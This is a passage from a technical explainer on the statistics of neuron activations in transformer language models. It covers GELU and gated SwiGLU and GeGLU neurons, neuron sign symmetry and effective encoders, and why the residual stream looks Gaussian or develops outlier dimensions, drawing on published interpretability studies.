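### From nearly linear to nearly ReLU

So far the standard deviation of the pre-activation has been 1. Changing it changes the effective shape of GELU, but not of ReLU. *IGLU* (Kang, Yang and Rocha Neto, 2026) studies the family xΦ(ax), where a sets how sharply the function switches from off to on. As a approaches 0, the function approaches x/2, and as a grows, it approaches ReLU.

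An ordinary GELU neuron can reproduce any member of this family. If we multiply its input weights and bias by a and divide its output weights by a, its contribution becomes axΦ(ax)/a = xΦ(ax). Training can therefore adjust how sharp each neuron's activation function is without an extra parameter. Layer normalisation doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the size of the layer's input but not the size of W_in.

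The first identity gives a way to measure how linear a neuron is. When the pre-activation is symmetric around 0, x/2 and the even part of GELU are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output is the sum of their variances. At a standard deviation of 1, x/2 contributes 0.25 out of 0.346, or 72 percent. The rest, along with the whole of the nonzero mean, comes from the even part. The same calculation at other scales gives:

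| Standard deviation of the pre-activation (mean 0) | Variance due to the linear part | Share of second moment from outputs below zero | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 38% | 0.29 |
| 1 | 72% | 1.9% | 3.08 |
| 10 | 73% | 0.002% | 2.39 |
| ReLU, at any scale | 73% | 0% | 2.41 |

When the input scale is 0.1, the neuron roughly halves its input, and its output is still almost Gaussian. The negative side is nearly as large as the positive side, and thresholds such as 0.17 are useless because hardly any activation of either sign reaches them. When the scale is 10, the negative side is negligible by comparison, because negative outputs still can't go below −0.17 while typical positive outputs are around 10.

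The linear part accounts for no more than 73 percent of the variance for ReLU because a symmetric input falls equally often on either side of the corner. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives the average slope of GELU over a Gaussian input, which is also the slope of the best straight-line fit. When the input has a mean of 0, the slope is ½ whatever the standard deviation. At a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, the slope is only 0.13 and the line accounts for about 25 percent of the variance. A neuron with this input is usually off, and it is much less linear than one whose input is centred on 0.

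If that neuron's pre-activation varied only slightly around −1, the neuron would be nearly linear again, but its activation would go down as its input went up, because the slope of GELU there is −0.08. A ReLU neuron in the same position would output zero throughout. A given neuron's regime depends on its learned weights and bias, and has to be measured in trained models.

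## What neuron activations look like in trained GELU models

Two studies have measured pre-activations in trained GPT-2-style models, one with per-neuron statistics and the other with per-token statistics.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues studied five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks and 98,304 neurons. The copies of each model differed only in their random seed. The study also covered Pythia-160M, a model from EleutherAI's Pythia family that is similar in size to GPT-2 small. All of these models use GELU.

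The researchers ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large text dataset. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron with the most correlated activations in each of the other four copies, then averaged the four correlations.

A high average is weak evidence by itself. The best of 98,304 candidates may correlate well by luck, or because many neurons respond to something simple such as a token's position. So Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search after multiplying each layer's activations by a random Gaussian matrix, which is approximately a rotation. This made each candidate a random mixture of all the neurons in a layer. There are as many mixtures as neurons, and they carry essentially the same information, but they lie along different axes. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a neuron's "excess correlation".

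If the neuron axes were arbitrary, a neuron in one copy would match random mixtures of neurons in another copy about as well as single neurons, and its excess correlation would be about 0. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 neurons (about 1.3 percent) had an excess correlation above 0.5, the cutoff for calling a neuron universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and higher, at 4.16 percent, in GPT-2 small. There is no principled cutoff, according to the paper.

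Separate training runs seem to have arrived at the same axes for these neurons. This goes further than the symmetry argument, which implies only that the architecture treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. But the neurons were compared only with random directions, which are a weak baseline. Another set of directions, such as a learned dictionary, might match even better between runs.

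### Two kinds of pre-activation distribution

The universal neurons have skewed, heavy-tailed pre-activations, while those of the other neurons are close to Gaussian. They also typically have a large negative input bias, which makes their mean pre-activation strongly negative, so their pre-activations are positive on relatively few tokens. Their weights are large too, which suggests that the neurons are useful, because training penalised large weights. All of these comparisons are with other neurons in the same layer, so we cannot infer from them how many standard deviations below zero a typical universal neuron's mean pre-activation lies.

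The distributions fit what many of these neurons respond to. The most common type responds to one word or part of a word and is found mostly in the first two layers. Such a neuron should be off on nearly every token and far above zero on its word, which produces a long positive tail. Other universal neurons respond to a comma in the previous position, to medical text or to a grammatical property such as negation.

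The study selected universal neurons by correlation, which may also explain part of the pattern. Suppose two neurons are each on for 1 percent of tokens, with activation 1 when on and 0 otherwise, and half of those tokens are the same. Their correlation is about 0.5, although they are on together for only 0.5 percent of tokens. Two neurons with near-Gaussian activations would need similar activations across many more tokens to reach the same correlation. A search based on correlation may therefore find shared features that are rarely active more easily than shared features that vary on every token.

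Some neurons are at the other extreme and are positive on almost all tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found that nearly all of these have output weights pointing almost opposite to their input weights. They are mostly in the first quarter of the network and are not universal. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not fully understand this result. These neurons may partly erase information. If a neuron's pre-activation stays well above zero, GELU passes it on almost unchanged, so the neuron would subtract part of the residual stream's component along its input direction.

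### One token at a time, before and after GELU

Zhou and Bordelon directly compared pre-activations with activations, using per-token statistics. Like GPT-2, their model uses GELU, but unlike GPT-2 it has RMSNorm, rotary position encodings and no biases. They trained every weight matrix with Muon, a recent optimiser, and completed only one full training run.

They recorded the MLP layers at initialisation and after 4,500 of the 6,200 training updates. The second checkpoint comes after about 2.4 billion tokens. At each checkpoint they sampled two positions in each of eight texts, which gave 16 vectors of 3,072 numbers per block. The table shows the median skewness and excess kurtosis of these vectors in the first block, along with a prediction for the untrained network.

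| First block | Skewness, untrained | Excess kurtosis, untrained | Skewness, update 4,500 | Excess kurtosis, update 4,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | −0.02 | 0.03 | 5.54 | 54.8 |
| Neuron activations | 1.67 | 3.09 | 10.92 | 138.1 |
| Neuron activations, Gaussian prediction | 1.68 | 3.18 | | |

The prediction uses the Gaussian calculation from the previous section, but with a smaller standard deviation. Each initial weight has variance 1/(3 × 768), and RMSNorm makes the mean square of the 768 inputs equal to 1, so the pre-activations have variance 1/3 and standard deviation 0.58. Applying GELU to a Gaussian with this standard deviation gives almost exactly the measured skewness and an excess kurtosis within 3 percent of the measured value. GELU therefore accounts for essentially all of the asymmetry and the heavy tail in the untrained network.

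After training, the first block's pre-activations are already heavy-tailed, with excess kurtosis between 29 and 79 in all 16 vectors. GELU makes the tail heavier by shrinking the negative values. This reduces the standard deviation, so the same large positive values lie more standard deviations from the mean.

The middle blocks stay much closer to Gaussian, which is why the median over all 12 blocks is so much lower, at 0.51.

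The single-word neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in the first two layers could explain why the first block is different. If each token drives its own few neurons far above zero, every token's vector will have a long positive tail. But a few neurons with large pre-activations on every token, like neuron 4 in the invented table earlier, would produce the same tail. This model has no biases, so such neurons would need an input that is present on every token. Distinguishing the two explanations would require following individual neurons over many more than 16 positions.

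### Responses to single concepts overlap

A heavy tail suggests that a neuron responds strongly to something rare, but it may be responding to several unrelated concepts. One way to check is to label the inputs by concept and plot the neuron's values for each concept separately.

In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared neurons' values across concepts in GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and two models of the BERT family. In a news dataset, for example, the concepts were world news, sports, business, and science and technology. They found that a neuron's values for one concept are roughly Gaussian, and that different concepts often have different means.

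Haider and colleagues use "neuron" for a coordinate of the hidden state, not for an MLP neuron. The distinction matters because a GELU neuron's activations cannot form a Gaussian centred near zero, since GELU's output never falls below −0.17. Their test for normality is lenient, as it allows the cumulative distribution to differ from a Gaussian's by up to 10 percentage points. A standard Gaussian with 1 percent of its values moved to 10 would still pass, despite an excess kurtosis of about 22. Such cases are probably not typical, because the average excess kurtosis they report is between 0 and 1.

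Their figures show more overlap between concepts than they suggest in describing it as limited. When they compared every pair of concepts for GPT-2 on the news dataset, only 23 percent of the comparisons showed an overlap below a quarter, while 24 percent showed an overlap above three-quarters. For Llama on a dataset of emotions, the figures were 4 and 42 percent. Concepts were better separated in some other cases, especially for BERT.

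Haider and colleagues also tried to erase one concept by setting coordinates to zero only when their values fell within 2.5 standard deviations of their means for that concept. In GPT-2, this reduced accuracy on the target news topic by 85 percentage points and on the other topics by 6. Setting the same coordinates to zero on every input reduced accuracy on the other topics by 15 points, so the ranges carry some information about the concept. In Llama, however, the range-based method reduced accuracy on the other topics by 48 points, as one would expect if the ranges overlap heavily.

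The best evidence on MLP neurons comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). The researchers looked for neurons in Pythia models that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security" but not to either word in other phrases. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly until the researchers examined a wider range of text. One neuron responded to "prime factors" but also to many unrelated phrases, including "International Coven".

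They then plotted the activations of three neurons from one layer that respond to "social security". Each neuron activated much more strongly on the phrase than on phrases containing only one of the two words. But some unrelated text activated each neuron even more strongly, so no cutoff on a single neuron could isolate the phrase. Adding the three activations separated it almost perfectly, because the neurons mostly responded to different unrelated text.

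The same study also found less mixed neurons, mainly in the middle layers, that were active almost only on French text or on code in the Go programming language. In the smallest model, fixing one French neuron at 0 raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 percent and hardly changed the loss on other text. The study does not claim that such neurons have only one meaning, because a random sample of text would probably miss a very rare second one.

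The two studies led by Gurnee interpret similar statistics in opposite ways. The 2024 study treats a negative bias and a heavy positive tail as expected of a neuron with a single meaning. The 2023 study treats large input weights and large negative biases as a sign of superposition, and finds the combination mainly in early layers. Both interpretations are reasonable, because a negative bias keeps a neuron off when its input is weak, which is useful whether the neuron responds to one rare feature or many. The shape of the distribution can therefore help find neurons worth examining, but it cannot show how many features they represent.

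### Measuring before GELU and probing after it

Researchers often use pre-activations to describe a neuron's distribution and activations to test what the neuron represents. The 2024 study computed skewness and kurtosis from values before GELU but computed correlations between neurons from values after it. The 2023 study trained its probes, simple classifiers that predict a feature from a model's internal values, on the values just after GELU because those values have a privileged basis.

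Pre-activations are better for plotting a neuron's distribution, because GELU squeezes all negative pre-activations into a narrow spike near zero. A histogram of activations therefore does not show whether a neuron's pre-activation is usually just below zero or far below it.

For a probe that uses one neuron, the choice between the activation and the pre-activation makes little difference. GELU never makes a negative input positive, and it is increasing for positive inputs. Any positive cutoff on the activation therefore selects the same tokens as some cutoff on the pre-activation.

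Adding up several neurons can give very different results before and after GELU. Suppose three neurons have pre-activations of 3, 3 and −8. These sum to −2, so the third neuron outweighs the evidence from the other two. After GELU, the values are about 3, 3 and 0, which sum to about 6. GELU limits how much one neuron can count against a feature, which helps when each neuron also responds to many other things.

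Another reason to probe after GELU is that a linear probe can then also detect what the nonlinearity has computed. GPT-2 small's 3,072 pre-activations are all linear functions of the same 768 normalised inputs, so even a linear probe that used all of them could detect only information that was already linearly available in those inputs. The down-projection takes the post-GELU values as input, so a probe on those values tests for information that the next linear step could use.

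### Exact zeros in ReLU transformers

GELU activations are almost never exactly zero, but we can compare GELU and ReLU transformers by counting positive activations. GELU's output has the same sign as its input, so the share of positive activations in a GELU model equals the share that would be nonzero if ReLU were applied to the same pre-activations.

Trained ReLU transformers are much sparser than they would be if their pre-activations followed a Gaussian centred on zero, which would make 50 percent of activations nonzero. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) reports that on average only 3.0 percent of neuron activations are nonzero in the language model T5-Base, and 6.3 percent in an image transformer. If all the pre-activations came from one Gaussian, its mean would have to be about 1.9 standard deviations below zero to give 3 percent. ReLU makes inactive neurons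 output exactly zero, but the model had to learn weights that put so many pre-activations below zero.

Some of the same neuron types also appear in both ReLU and GELU models. Researchers studying OPT, a family of ReLU language models, had found neurons that respond to a token's position. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues applied the same method to their GELU models and found similar neurons with a variety of positional patterns. The choice between ReLU and GELU may therefore affect what a neuron responds to less than it affects the exact shape of the neuron's activations.

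### How much of the shape comes from GELU

For most neurons in the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, GELU seems to produce most of the asymmetry and heavy tail in the activations, because the pre-activations have little of either. Training still has a large influence through the mean and spread of the pre-activations, as the Gaussian calculation showed.

GELU and the learned weights both shape the activations of a neuron that has learned to detect a rare feature. Suppose the feature is present on 1 percent of tokens and sets the neuron's pre-activation to 5. On all other tokens, the pre-activation is Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.

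| | Before GELU | After GELU |
|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 5.5 | about 60 |
| Share of variance from tokens with the feature | 26% | 78% |

The neuron detects the feature before GELU acts, but most of its variance at that point comes from tokens where the feature is absent. GELU removes most of this background and leaves the response to the feature almost unchanged. The learned tail alone gives an excess kurtosis of 5.5 and GELU acting on the background alone gives about 22, but together they give 60. Because the two effects reinforce each other, we cannot split the total into a learned part and a part due to GELU. They probably also reinforce each other in the first block of Zhou and Bordelon's model, where excess kurtosis rises from 54.8 to 138.1.

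## Gated activations: neurons with two signs

A GPT-2 neuron can write strongly in only one direction, because GELU's output never falls below −0.17. Most recent open models use gated MLP layers, where this limit doesn't apply. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models with a gated design called SwiGLU. Google's Gemma models use a similar design, GeGLU.

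### Two input vectors for each neuron

An ordinary neuron has one vector of input weights, whereas a gated neuron has two, w_gate and w_up. Their dot products with the normalised input x give a gate value g = w_gate · x and a linear input u = w_up · x. The neuron's activation is

a = σ(g) · u

and the layer adds a · w_out to the residual stream, where w_out is the neuron's column of the down-projection. In GeGLU, σ is GELU. In SwiGLU it is SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)), also known as Swish, which looks much like GELU but has a lower minimum of about −0.28. Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) introduced both designs without bias terms, and Llama-style models omit them too.

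The gate is open when g is well above zero and closed when g is well below it. With g and u each set to 4 or −4, there are four cases:

| g | u | SwiGLU activation | GeGLU activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15.7 | 16.0 |
| 4 | −4 | −15.7 | −16.0 |
| −4 | 4 | −0.29 | −0.0005 |
| −4 | −4 | 0.29 | 0.0005 |

The gate is open for both large activations, and each has the same sign as u. When the gate is closed, σ(g) is small and negative, so the activation is small and has the opposite sign to u.

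A closed gate can still produce a large activation, because u has no limit. But for an activation of size 16 with g below zero, the size of u would have to be at least about 57 in SwiGLU or 94 in GeGLU. Shazeer also describes a "bilinear" layer with no σ, in which a = g · u. All four cases would have size 16 in that layer, so the nonlinearity is what suppresses the activation in two of them.

### Heavy tails on both sides

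For GeGLU, we repeat the earlier Gaussian calculation with g and u as independent standard Gaussians. The second moment is 0.425, the same as for GELU, but the mean and skewness are both 0. Excess kurtosis rises from 3.08 to 18.6. Nearly half of the activations lie within 0.1 of zero, compared with about 12 percent for a Gaussian with the same variance.

This shape comes from multiplying two numbers that are usually modest but occasionally both large. Yang, Jang and colleagues (2026) show in *Knowledge-Preserving LLM Architecture Standardization* that the activation of a SwiGLU neuron without biases grows quadratically as its input is scaled up, while that of a GELU neuron grows linearly. A single SwiGLU neuron of this kind therefore cannot copy a GELU neuron exactly. The multiplication also suppresses weak inputs. In GeGLU, g = u = 0.2 gives an activation of 0.023, and making both inputs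 20 times larger makes the activation about 690 times larger. This suppression may partly replace the large negative biases that keep selective GPT-2 neurons off.

Because the mean activation is 0, the layer also has no mean vector to raise the cosine similarity between unrelated tokens, which was about 0.19 in the GELU calculation. The mean is 0 only if g and u are uncorrelated; with correlation ρ, it is ρ/2.

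Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured trained gated neurons, mainly in Gemma 3 4B, which has 10,240 of them in each of its 34 layers. They describe the typical distribution as sharply peaked at zero with heavy tails on both sides. A mixture of Laplace distributions fits the histogram they show, for one neuron in layer 22, better than a Gaussian does. Nearly all of the large activations had a positive g, and their u was positive about as often as negative.

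They suggest that the network uses these tails to represent important features, partly because the largest activations account for much of the model's behaviour. The argument depends on this behavioural evidence, because independent Gaussian inputs with no features would also produce a sharp peak and two heavy tails.

### The sign of one neuron is a convention

Take one gated neuron and reverse the signs of w_up and w_out, leaving w_gate alone. The linear input becomes −u, and the neuron's contribution to the residual stream becomes

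σ(g) · (−u) · (−w_out) = σ(g) · u · w_out

This is the same vector as before, so the model's function hasn't changed, but the neuron's activation now has the opposite sign on every token. Random initialisation is equally likely to produce either version, and nothing in training favours one over the other.

Whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a word therefore depends on both the sign of its activation and its output direction, w_out. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron in layer 30 of the open model OLMo-7B that promotes the word "when" through negative activations. Its w_out points away from "when", so a negative multiple of w_out points towards it.

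Two neurons that do the same job in a gated layer can have skewness of 4 and −4, so averaging skewness over the layer may give a value near 0 even if every neuron is strongly one-sided. Averaging the absolute value of each neuron's skewness avoids this problem. Kurtosis doesn't depend on the sign.

The scale of a gated neuron is also arbitrary, because u enters the activation linearly. Per-token kurtosis therefore has the same weakness as in a ReLU layer. Weight decay favours some scales over others because it penalises large weights, but the penalty is the same for either sign.

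The signs can still be informative. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) recorded only the signs of SwiGLU activations for single-token inputs and found that they carried readable information about concepts from a list of 175. Each neuron was scored separately, so the neurons did not need to share a sign convention. The evidence is correlational, and the study does not claim that these neurons cause the model to represent the concepts.

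### Effective input directions

A gated neuron reads two directions, but Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that at high activations it is selective for only one, and that the activation's sign determines which. Their derivation uses the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input x increases the activation fastest.

1. Differentiating a = σ(g) · u gives σ′(g) · u · w_gate + σ(g) · w_up.
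2. If g is large, σ(g) is close to g and the slope σ′(g) is close to 1. The gradient is then approximately u · w_gate + g · w_up.
3. If u and g also have similar magnitudes, this is approximately g(w_up + w_gate) when u is positive and g(w_up − w_gate) when u is negative.

The paper calls w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate the neuron's effective encoders. An algebraic identity makes the result easier to see. With the gate open, a is approximately

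g · u = ¼(g + u)² − ¼(g − u)²

Here g + u is the dot product of x with w_gate + w_up, and g − u is its dot product with w_gate − w_up. The activation is strongly positive when x has a large component along w_gate + w_up, and strongly negative when x has a large component along w_gate − w_up. The paper's second encoder points the opposite way from w_gate − w_up because the gradient points in the direction that raises a negative activation towards zero.

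To check the approximation, Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B and averaged the gradient directions at high activations. The averages roughly matched the two predicted directions.

### Where the approximation fails

The derivation holds only when u and g are similar in size. If g = 1 and u = 5 in GeGLU, the exact gradient is about 5.4 w_gate + 0.84 w_up, which points almost entirely along w_gate. If g = 0, the w_up term is zero and the gradient is ½u · w_gate.

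Even with the gate wide open, a neuron doesn't behave like a threshold on a single direction. These four inputs all have the same projection onto w_up + w_gate, because g + u = 8 in each:

| g | u | GeGLU activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −9 |

The effective encoders also depend on the arbitrary scale of w_up. Multiplying w_up by 10 and dividing w_out by 10 leaves the model unchanged, but it rotates w_up + w_gate almost to the direction of w_up, while the true gradient keeps its direction. One remedy is to divide w_up and w_gate by their lengths before adding or subtracting them. If the two are orthogonal and the gate is open, then among inputs of a given length, the one with the largest positive activation lies exactly along the sum of these unit vectors.

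Normalising also guarantees that the two effective directions are orthogonal. The dot product of w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate is |w_up|² − |w_gate|², which is zero when w_up and w_gate have equal lengths, whatever the angle between them. Shabalin and Piotrowski say their effective directions are approximately orthogonal because w_up and w_gate are, but that isn't enough. If w_up and w_gate are orthogonal with lengths 2 and 1, the effective directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

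Finally, the approximation ignores closed gates, which can matter even though their outputs are small. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in layer 31 of OLMo-7B whose w_out points away from the word "again", so its strong positive activations suppress that word. But in some contexts where "again" is a plausible next word, g is slightly negative and u is positive, so the activation is weakly negative and promotes "again".

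*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) provides causal evidence that models use the negative side of smooth activation functions. Clamping only the negative pre-activations of a small group of neurons damaged the model's grammar and predictions far more than control interventions did. A description based only on large activations would miss both effects.

### Classifying gated neurons by their weights

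Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by the cosine similarity of the output vector w_out with each of the two input vectors, w_gate and w_up. They count a similarity as clearly different from zero if its magnitude exceeds 0.5. They use the absolute value of the similarity with w_gate, because the sign symmetry reverses w_out but not w_gate. The sign of the similarity with w_up is meaningful, because w_up and w_out reverse together.

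The resulting six classes are below, with each one's share of the 352,256 neurons in OLMo-7B.

| Class | Similarity of w_up and w_out | Absolute similarity of w_gate and w_out | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Positive | High | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | Positive | Near zero | 34.7% |
| Depletion | Negative | High | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | Negative | Near zero | 3.5% |
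| Proportional change | Near zero | High | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Near zero | 54.6% |

A conditional enrichment neuron amplifies the residual stream's component along w_up when the gate is open. If that component is negative, u and the activation are negative too, so the neuron makes the component more negative. The neuron therefore writes opposite vectors for the two signs but amplifies the component in both cases. A conditional depletion neuron shrinks the component, whether it is positive or negative. A proportional change neuron writes along the gate's direction, and u determines the amount and sign of its output.

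The study covers 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In all of them, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, and the last layers tend towards depletion. In Llama-3.2-3B, about 25 percent of all neurons write to a direction they read, and the share rises to up to 50 percent in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In GPT-2, by contrast, neurons that write against their input direction are mostly in the first quarter of the network.

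The cutoff of 0.5 is somewhat arbitrary, but similarities of that size are far beyond chance, since two random vectors in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.016. The label "orthogonal output" is loose, as many neurons in that class have similarities well away from zero. The class names describe geometry, and Gerstner and Schütze had not yet run ablations to test whether the neurons play the roles the names suggest.

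In most neurons w_gate and w_up are nearly orthogonal, but Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons in which both seemed to represent the same concept, a pattern they call double checking. Two orthogonal vectors can both be similar to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron with (1, 0) and (0, 1) as its input vectors has a strong positive activation only if both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane instead of half. The shared direction (1, 1) is the sum of the two input vectors, so double checking has the same geometry as Shabalin and Piotrowski's positive effective encoder.

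### Counting each neuron as two units

For interpretation, it makes sense to split each gated neuron into a positive unit with activation max(a, 0) and output vector w_out, and a negative unit with activation max(−a, 0) and output vector −w_out. Their contributions add up to a · w_out, so the split preserves the neuron's output. Both units have non-negative activations, and at most one is active on any token. Reversing the neuron's sign convention only swaps the two labels. With this split, a layer of Gemma 3 4B has 20,480 units.

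Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating the two signs as separate semantic units when comparing neurons with learned dictionaries, and do so in their own comparison with transcoders. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* also generates two descriptions of each neuron. It treats w_gate as controlling whether the neuron fires and w_up as setting the sign, so each description combines the gate's concepts with those from one side of w_up.

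The two units need not be equally active or interpretable. Gerstner and Schütze examined six OLMo-7B neurons in detail over 20 million tokens. In four of them, the largest positive activation was at least five times the size of the largest negative one. One neuron's activations, for example, ranged from −3.7 to 18.6. The side with the larger peak was often easier to interpret.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the roughly equal regimes in Gemma, because Gerstner and Schütze chose neurons from the last layers that strongly promote or suppress particular words, and they compared peaks, not frequencies. In three of the four neurons, w_gate and w_up also have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, so u tends to be positive when the gate is open. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two vectors are nearly orthogonal in the fourth.

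Splitting by sign doesn't separate open gates from closed ones. In the Gaussian calculation, half of the positive unit's nonzero activations come from cases where g and u are both negative, but these make up only 1.9 percent of its total squared size. Keeping only the largest activations removes most of these cases. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest keeping about 64 activations per token in each layer, ranked by absolute value. As with GELU thresholds, this ranking doesn't account for the length of w_out unless one corrects for it.

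## What the down-projection and the residual sum do to the distribution

The down-projection and the residual sum only rescale and add numbers, but they can remove nearly all of the skew and heavy tails that the nonlinearity produced, whether or not the neurons are gated. In many trained models, though, a few coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest, and most of the evidence points to the optimiser as the main cause.

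### Why the sum looks Gaussian

Each coordinate of GPT-2 small's MLP output is a weighted sum of 3,072 neuron activations, plus a bias. The per-token and per-coordinate statistics of this sum are both close to Gaussian, but for different reasons.

For a single token, the 3,072 activations are fixed numbers, and each of the 768 output coordinates is a weighted sum of them, with weights from a different row of W_out. In an untrained layer, these weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean 0, so each sum is Gaussian too. The MLP output therefore looks like 768 draws from one Gaussian with mean 0, however skewed the activations are and even though the large ones are all positive. This holds even if only one neuron is active, because the output is then a multiple of that neuron's column of W_out, whose entries are Gaussian draws.

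For one coordinate over many tokens, the weights are fixed and the activations vary. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities is approximately Gaussian if none of them dominates. If the neurons are independent, the coordinate's excess kurtosis is

Σ_j p_j² κ_j

where κ_j is neuron j's excess kurtosis and p_j is the share of the coordinate's variance that comes from neuron j. Suppose all 3,072 neurons have equal shares and an excess kurtosis of 3.08, GELU's value for standard Gaussian input. The coordinate's excess kurtosis is then 3.08/3,072, or 0.001. Skewness shrinks more slowly. If all the output weights had the same sign, it would fall from 1.77 to 0.03, but with mixed signs the neurons' skews also largely cancel. Ji and colleagues prove a similar result for a dense orthogonal weight matrix, which divides excess kurtosis by roughly the number of inputs.

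The coordinate's mean over tokens can differ from 0 because GELU's mean output is 0.282. With random weights, the mean is typically about half a standard deviation above or below 0.

### Dominant neurons and aligned weights

Because the formula squares each neuron's share of the variance, a single dominant neuron can greatly raise a coordinate's excess kurtosis. A neuron that is on for one token in a thousand has an excess kurtosis of about 995. If 3,072 such neurons contributed equally to a coordinate, the coordinate's excess kurtosis would be only 0.32, but one that supplied 10 percent of the variance would add 0.1² × 995, or about 10.

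The neurons may also not be independent. Suppose the MLP output is three times as long on half of all tokens as on the other half. Even if every token's vector looked Gaussian, each coordinate would have an excess kurtosis of 1.92 over tokens, because its values would come from a mixture of a narrow Gaussian and a wide one.

Aligned output weights can make one coordinate much larger than the others. Suppose all the weights in W_out have the same magnitude w, and their signs are random in every row except one, where all 3,072 weights are positive. If the pre-activations are independent standard Gaussians, an ordinary coordinate has a root-mean-square value of about 36w, because most contributions cancel. The aligned coordinate is about 866w, or 24 times as large, because the neurons' positive means add up. It varies between tokens by only about 4 percent. This one coordinate would raise the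 excess kurtosis of the token's 768 values from about 0 to about 139.

The residual sum can magnify much weaker alignments. GPT-2 small has 24 attention and MLP layers in total. Suppose each adds 3 to the same coordinate, while the other coordinates of its output are independent standard Gaussian draws. That coordinate wouldn't stand out in a single layer's output, since the largest of 768 Gaussian draws is usually about 3, and the excess kurtosis would be only 0.04. After 24 layers, the coordinate has reached 72 while the others have a standard deviation of 4.9, and the excess kurtosis is about 36.

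Adding the layers' outputs together would make the stream more Gaussian if they were unrelated, but in practice they are somewhat related. In a GPT-2 model that Zhou and Bordelon trained with AdamW, the outputs of successive blocks had an average cosine similarity of 0.18. Ji and colleagues point out that the residual connection carries each coordinate forward unchanged, so it does not average away an existing heavy tail.

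### Before and after the down-projection in a trained model

In Zhou and Bordelon's other GPT-2-style model, trained with Muon, the sum changes the distribution greatly. The table gives median per-token statistics for the model's first block, starting with the neuron activations from the earlier table.

| First block | Skewness, untrained | Excess kurtosis, untrained | Skewness, update 4,500 | Excess kurtosis, update 4,500 |
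|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activations | 1.67 | 3.09 | 10.92 | 138.1 |
| MLP output | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Residual stream after the block | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.12 |

The excess kurtosis of 768 Gaussian draws typically differs from 0 by about 0.18, so none of the values for the MLP output or the residual stream is distinguishable from a Gaussian's. One matrix multiplication reduces the excess kurtosis from 138 to about 0.

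The later blocks seem similar. Zhou and Bordelon plotted pairs of quantities measured on the same residual coordinate at the end of training, such as its values after blocks 1 and 6. If the distribution were Gaussian, 5 percent of the points should fall outside the ellipse they drew. The actual share ranged from 3.9 to 6.6 percent.

These results probably depend on the optimiser. Zhou and Bordelon's theory predicts that, in the limit of very wide and deep networks, the residual stream stays Gaussian under Muon or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but in general not under Adam. Most published language models that researchers study were trained with Adam or a close variant.

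### Elhage and colleagues' experiments on outlier dimensions

Elhage and colleagues (2023) started from Tim Dettmers's finding that some residual stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. By the rotation argument, we have no reason to expect this from the architecture. A large feature in a random direction would add only about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates.

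They first reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional residual stream. They called any value above 6 in magnitude an outlier and counted the dimensions that contained at least one in a batch of 131,072 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier dimensions, or about 2 to 5 percent, and the number grew through the layers.

Because the threshold of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured per-token kurtosis, which was far above the Gaussian value. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same vectors, excess kurtosis fell almost exactly to 0. The rotation preserved all the information but spread each large value over all the coordinates. In 768 dimensions, a coordinate 24 times larger than the rest would add only about 0.87 times their typical size to each rotated coordinate. A stream can therefore have Gaussian-looking coordinates and still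 contain one very strong direction.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause:

- **Layer normalisation.** They trained a model with the modified normalisation described earlier, which has no preferred axes. It performed as well as the original, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.
- **Numerical precision.** Floating-point numbers lose precision when large and small values are added, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. But the weight rotation described earlier left the loss almost unchanged.
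- **One shared rotation during training.** They inserted the same fixed random rotation wherever a layer wrote to the stream and its inverse wherever a layer read from it. The stream's excess kurtosis was now almost exactly 0. Once the inverse rotation had returned the vectors to the axes used inside the layers, the heavy tails reappeared at about their original strength.
- **A different rotation at every read and write.** Excess kurtosis in the stream was again almost exactly 0. Inside the layers there were only small tails, mostly early in the network.

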